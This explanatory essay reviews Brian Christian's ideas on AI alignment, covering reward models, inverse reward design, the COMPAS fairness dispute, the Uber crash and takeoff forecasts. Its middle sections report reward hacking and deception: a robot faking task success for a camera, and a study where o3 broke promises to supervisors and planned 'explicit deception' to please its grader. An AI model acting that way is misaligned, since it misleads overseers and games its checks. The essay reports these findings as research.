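As with a backflip, people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can define one. In 2021 Christian was following work by Daniel Ziegler and others at OpenAI, who were using human feedback to train language models to summarise text. OpenAI later used the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make GPT-3 better at following instructions, and then to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. People compare written answers instead of video clips, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. OpenAI then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

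Christian questioned how far such comparisons could go. He imagined showing people two simulated front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and asking which portrayed a happier world, but said it would not be so simple. A person can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, but judging a legal argument or a large program takes expertise and time.

Christian, now a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has studied reward models with colleagues at Oxford. For *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), they had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer (a word or part of a word) to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Scores differed considerably between models trained for similar purposes, and depended on how the researchers framed the question. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value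 Biases from Pretraining* (2026), found that some of these differences come from the language model a developer starts with. They persisted even when two reward models learned from identical human choices, so a reward model reflects more than the preferences of the people who trained it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Christian's favourite response to uncertainty about values applies even when a designer has written down a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot does well in tests on terrain with only dirt and grass, but later it encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover. If the robot takes that function literally, it may drive into the lava.

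Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the robot to treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted, assuming she was more likely to write a reward if it led to good results in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so a reward that punished lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it, and her choice doesn't show which she meant.

A robot that knows this can still drive into the lava. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, the route through one square of lava takes 4 steps, and the way round takes 8. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The lava route then scores −14, −4 or +6, an average of −4, which beats −8 for the way round, so a robot that maximises the average takes the lava route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot planned for the worst case instead, so it would compare −14 with −8 and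 go round.

In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had forgotten that lava might exist and the robot had no lava detector. But the grids were small, and the designers were simulated too. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Asking the designer what they want could help. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asked its designer to choose between possible reward functions, and it substantially outperformed the original method in tests.

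A system that is unsure of its reward also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to suggests it has misjudged what they want. This idea excited Christian at first, but then he saw how delicate it was. A driver might knock the button that disengages the autopilot while reaching for a drink, and the car would be right to ignore the signal. But a car that can overrule its driver can also do so for bad reasons.

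### Bullshit before deception?

Asking people works only if they can see what happened. Christian recalled an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a particular place. It moved the object to the wrong place, but the result looked right from the camera's angle.

Christian regarded this as bullshitting rather than lying. A liar knows the truth and what you believe, and wants you to believe something false, while a bullshitter just says whatever works. The robot had never had examples that distinguished being in the right place from appearing to be there. Christian expected "a long slog" through failures of this kind before anyone had to worry about deliberate deception, though he thought it would come eventually.

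*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model was trying to do what people wanted or what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, would reward. The study used versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The model's behaviour looks the same either way as long as people and the grader favour the same thing, so the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

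Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task that tempted it to break the promise. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's honesty depended heavily on this belief, and it broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. Before it read any of the documents, it was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

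Some of the model's written reasoning fits Christian's definition of lying. In one run, the late version wrote that leadership wanted honesty but the grader would want passing tests. It planned to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Højmark and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such explicit planning is. They also planted the beliefs, and the o3 they tested lacked the safety training of the model OpenAI sold. But released models can be dishonest too. Most of those in the UK AI Security Institute's tests would not admit to cheating.

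Christian was right that bullshit would come first, but wrong to expect a long interval before deception. He also treated the two as separate stages, when the same training can encourage both. Training a model to seek a grader's approval can reward bullshit, but it rewards outright lies more if they score better. The model can also pass an honesty test just by recognising that the test rewards honesty.

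Christian foresaw one advantage of questioning a language model rather than a human witness. Researchers can ask the model a question, rewind it, and ask something else to expose contradictions. Højmark and colleagues used a similar advantage in their experiment when they gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs to see which copy kept its promise, which would be impossible with a person.

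## What lessons did Christian draw about unfair algorithms and advanced AI?

Christian's main lesson is that unfair algorithms and unsafe advanced AI are one problem. He told Wiblin and Harris that people want a machine-learning system to do what they want, whether it is a parole score with six adjustable numbers or a language model with 100 billion. When he started on the book, about half of the people he asked agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, agreed early on and thought people underestimated how much the two problems had in common, even at a technical level. Christian believed that more people had since come to accept the idea than had turned against it. Two of his cases are better evidence for judging the claim than his interviewees' opinions, which can't settle it.

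### Fair in which sense?

In the summer of 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire and receive a score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters compared the scores with arrests over the next two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

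| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but flagged | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but not flagged | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Flagged, and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the third row shows. Both were right about the numbers. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a processing error that had raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changes the percentages in the third row but has little effect on the first two.

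An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group reoffend, and 50 of the 200 in another. In each group, a program flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend. Flags are therefore correct 60% of the time in both groups, and the program misses 20 of the 50 reoffenders in each. It also flags 20 people in each group who don't reoffend. They make up 40% of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group, but only 13% of the 150 in the second.

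Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a better-designed program can't avoid this. The quantities obey

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. FPR is the share of harmless people the program flags, FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. In the example, the last two factors are the same for both groups and multiply to 0.4. The first factor is 1 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, which gives FPRs of 40% and 13%. A designer could equalise the FPRs by flagging another 40 harmless people in the second group, but then only 30 of the 90 people flagged in that group would be reoffenders.

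In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in wrongful flags was unavoidable. But the difference in reoffending rates explains only part of the imbalance. If flags had been equally reliable for both groups and COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, black defendants who did not reoffend would have been about 1.6 times as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged, rather than the actual 1.9 times.

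*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, has a similar proof for scores that are probabilities. Calibration requires that 60% of the people who score 60% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg and colleagues also required harmless people to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and reoffenders to have the same average score, y. If the scores are calibrated, each group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders. In the example above, 50x + 50y = 50 and 150x + 50y = 50. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x = 0, so y = 1. When the base rates differ, only a program that predicts perfectly can meet all three conditions.

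How much this matters depends on what a court does with the flag. If each flag adds a year in jail, harmless people in the first group serve an average of 0.4 extra years and those in the second serve 0.13, a difference of about three months. Chouldechova pointed out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, in which case a flag may benefit the person who receives it.

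COMPAS supports Christian's lesson in one respect, because courts care about crime but the data record arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the program has the same fault as the bicycle that rode in circles, since its target is close to what people want but not the same. The conflict between the two kinds of fairness is a different problem. Each kind has an exact definition, but no program can meet both, so people have to decide which matters more.

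### A pedestrian missing from the data

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a street. Christian, who had read the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, said the car's software kept switching between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, because it detected a bicycle but nobody riding it. After every switch, it recalculated her likely path from scratch. As far as he understood, the training data also had no jaywalkers, only people using crossings.

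Christian compared the crash with a photo-captioning system that labelled African Americans as gorillas, and with image recognisers that failed on women of colour. Fairness researchers would say the data underrepresented a group, and safety researchers would say the world differed from the training data, but both would be describing the same fault. This makes the crash better evidence for his lesson than COMPAS. More examples of jaywalkers might have helped the car, but more data would not remove the conflict in COMPAS unless it made the predictions perfect.

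Christian also mentioned causes unrelated to data. Uber had cut the number of safety staff in each car from two to one, and the remaining person was apparently distracted. Uber had also overridden the car's ordinary automatic braking because it interfered with the company's own system.

Christian was haunted by the idea of a model powerful enough to make the world fit its mistakes. For example, if a car's software has no category for jaywalkers and the car kills them, the model eventually becomes correct because no jaywalkers are left.

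Christian discussed a way to make a neural network cautious when it is uncertain, like a human driver who brakes when they can't tell what is ahead. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who developed the method, run the network on the same image several times, switching off a different random part each time. If the answer barely changes, the network is fairly certain, but if it varies a lot, the car should slow down.

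Caution matters most before an action that can't be undone, but "impact" is hard to define. Christian repeated a joke about an AI that cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient, because without the cure the patient would have died anyway. Researchers have had some success in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent pushes boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there forever. A penalty for irreversible moves teaches the agent to avoid corners unless it has no other way to finish. Alex Turner instead picked a few goals at random and penalised actions that would put them out of reach. This protected many things people care about, even though nobody had listed them. Christian thought it was far from obvious that either method would work outside these simulated worlds.

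### One problem, but two communities

Christian had begun to see joint papers from safety and fairness researchers, but these still seem to be uncommon. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If the two groups were the same size and chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. A handful of researchers account for much of the contact between the groups, and removing even a few of them from the network leaves the groups considerably more separate. The study also found substantial overlap in the topics they work on, which supports Christian's view that the problems are related, even though the researchers mostly work separately.

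The philosopher Travis LaCroix agrees with Christian that present-day harms are alignment problems, but gives a different reason. As Nyrup explains in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a review of LaCroix's 2025 textbook, LaCroix starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal, such as a client, gives a task to an agent, such as a lawyer. Problems can arise when the agent works towards a poor substitute for the principal's objective, when the principal lacks information about the agent, or when several principals want different things. LaCroix applies all three problems to people who delegate tasks to AI.

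LaCroix's account deals with COMPAS better than Christian's does. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, a judge may not know how the program reaches a score, and defendants and courts want different things from it. But LaCroix also challenges the idea of a single technical project, because he regards alignment as fundamentally a social problem. He criticises existing methods, including those of AI safety research, and sees more promise in regulation, democratic engagement and participatory research.

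Nyrup accepts the part about objectives but thinks LaCroix stretches the rest too far. A lawyer usually knows more than the client about the lawyer's own work, while an AI system may have no such knowledge of itself. And if a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, part of the injustice is that nobody delegated anything on the child's behalf. Nyrup would use "value alignment" only for badly chosen objectives. In that sense, Christian's lesson covers the arrest data in COMPAS but not the choice between two kinds of fairness.

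### Is climate change an alignment problem?

Christian uses the term more broadly than Nyrup does, and told Wiblin that climate change and inequality are alignment problems too. Societies adopted measures such as quarterly profits and GDP per person, which track what people care about until someone optimizes them too hard. Those measures left out sea level, which got worse as a result. The world's failure to solve these problems contributed to his pessimism about AI.

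Wiblin objected that everyone has long known that maximising profit harms the climate. He argued that the harm continues because some groups benefit from it and the majority who lose can't coordinate or are losing the political fight, so stating the goal better would not stop it. Christian called this "totally fair". He took it as a sobering reminder that advanced AI would also arrive in a world of rival interests and races between developers, where careful instructions would not be enough.

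He had still hoped that preference learning might help. People could compare two hypothetical societies, as they had compared clips of a backflipping robot, and a system could infer the policies they wanted. But people disagree about societies much more than about backflips. Suppose one person ranks three societies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model trained on their pooled choices would give all three societies the same score. Christian knew of this problem, which economists have studied since Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, and called it perhaps the next frontier.

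### Advanced AI from familiar methods

Wiblin also asked about MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit, which he associated with the views that AI might improve very suddenly, that nobody can make current methods safe in much more powerful systems, and that superhuman AI would transform the world quickly. Christian shared none of these views. He expected AI to pass human ability gradually and with warning, a path known as a slow takeoff, and advanced AI to look much like the machine learning of 2021. But he thought the stakes were so high that he was relieved MIRI was working on the alternative scenario. He thought it should have more resources, and said he would rest easier with several hundred people on the problem.

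He has been right about familiar methods so far. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip experiment, argued for preparing for this possibility in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. He used "prosaic" to describe AI that needs no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. In a retrospective also titled *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) writes that this has become more or less the standard way of thinking about AI safety. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, points out that developers had aligned that AI using only prosaic methods.

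Continuity is less reassuring than Christian made it sound. Christiano's essay argued that people would not know how to align prosaic AI and might learn little about alignment while building it. He thought this made the problem urgent, because researchers could already start work on it.

Christian also predicted that training language models to fill in missing text would reach its limits, because people speak to get something they want and adjust what they say to what the listener seems to understand. He expected progress to come from combining language models with systems like DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. He was half right, since developers still start with text prediction but now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which gives models something closer to goals.

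Much of the danger also now seems to come from that addition. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at Anthropic, considers it increasingly unlikely that text prediction alone will produce a misaligned system with coherent aims. Its greater concern is rewarding models for results on long real-world tasks, since gaining resources and power helps with almost any such task. The author had earlier estimated a 20% to 25% chance of catastrophe from this kind of training.

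### Are present systems alignable?

Christian told Wiblin that people were "sort of" able to align the systems of 2021. Many researchers would say something similar about today's systems. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum essay, argues that some older fears don't apply to language models, but guesses that only 10% to 20% of the necessary work is done and doubts that the rest will be finished in time.

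The cheating rates from Gray Swan's tests support a narrower version of Christian's claim, that developers can make systems behave well in tests, though not all developers do. But MIRI distrusts good behaviour in tests as evidence. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that training selects for how a system behaves and cannot give it a particular goal or confirm that it has one. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food came along. A system could similarly learn a substitute for what its developers wanted and show the difference only once it was powerful. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

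The argument doesn't give that figure enough support. It shows that good behaviour might conceal a bad goal, which is much weaker than showing that it nearly always will. Still, the experiment with OpenAI's o3 is a small example of the failure MIRI describes, because the model's honesty came to depend on what it believed its grader wanted.

### Would a slow takeoff help?

Christian's forecast of a slow takeoff has held up so far. After GPT-3, AI improved over several years, with many public failures, rather than becoming superhuman overnight. It is harder to predict what will happen once AI can do most of the work of improving AI.

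In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview on 16 November 2026, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%, and considerably higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He is much less pessimistic than MIRI, but he thinks a rapid "intelligence explosion" could come soon. AI may therefore approach human ability gradually and then surpass it very quickly.

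Even a slower transition might not be enough. In the forum discussion of *The Problem*, one critic argued that three years with AI of roughly human ability would make takeover seem about three times less likely, because people could use those systems for safety work. An opponent answered with a story about raising a dragon, in which however slowly the dragon grows, the lessons learned while it is small have to work the first time it is big enough to burn down the city. The critic replied that lessons often carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

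The dragon story is right that there is a test nobody can safely run in advance, but it doesn't show that people will fail it. Extra time would let them look for problems that appear early, provided they use it. Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the explosion. Halberstadt has a similar hope, because AI has already solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't benefit its solver, whereas a misaligned AI would have a reason to make a bad alignment plan look good.
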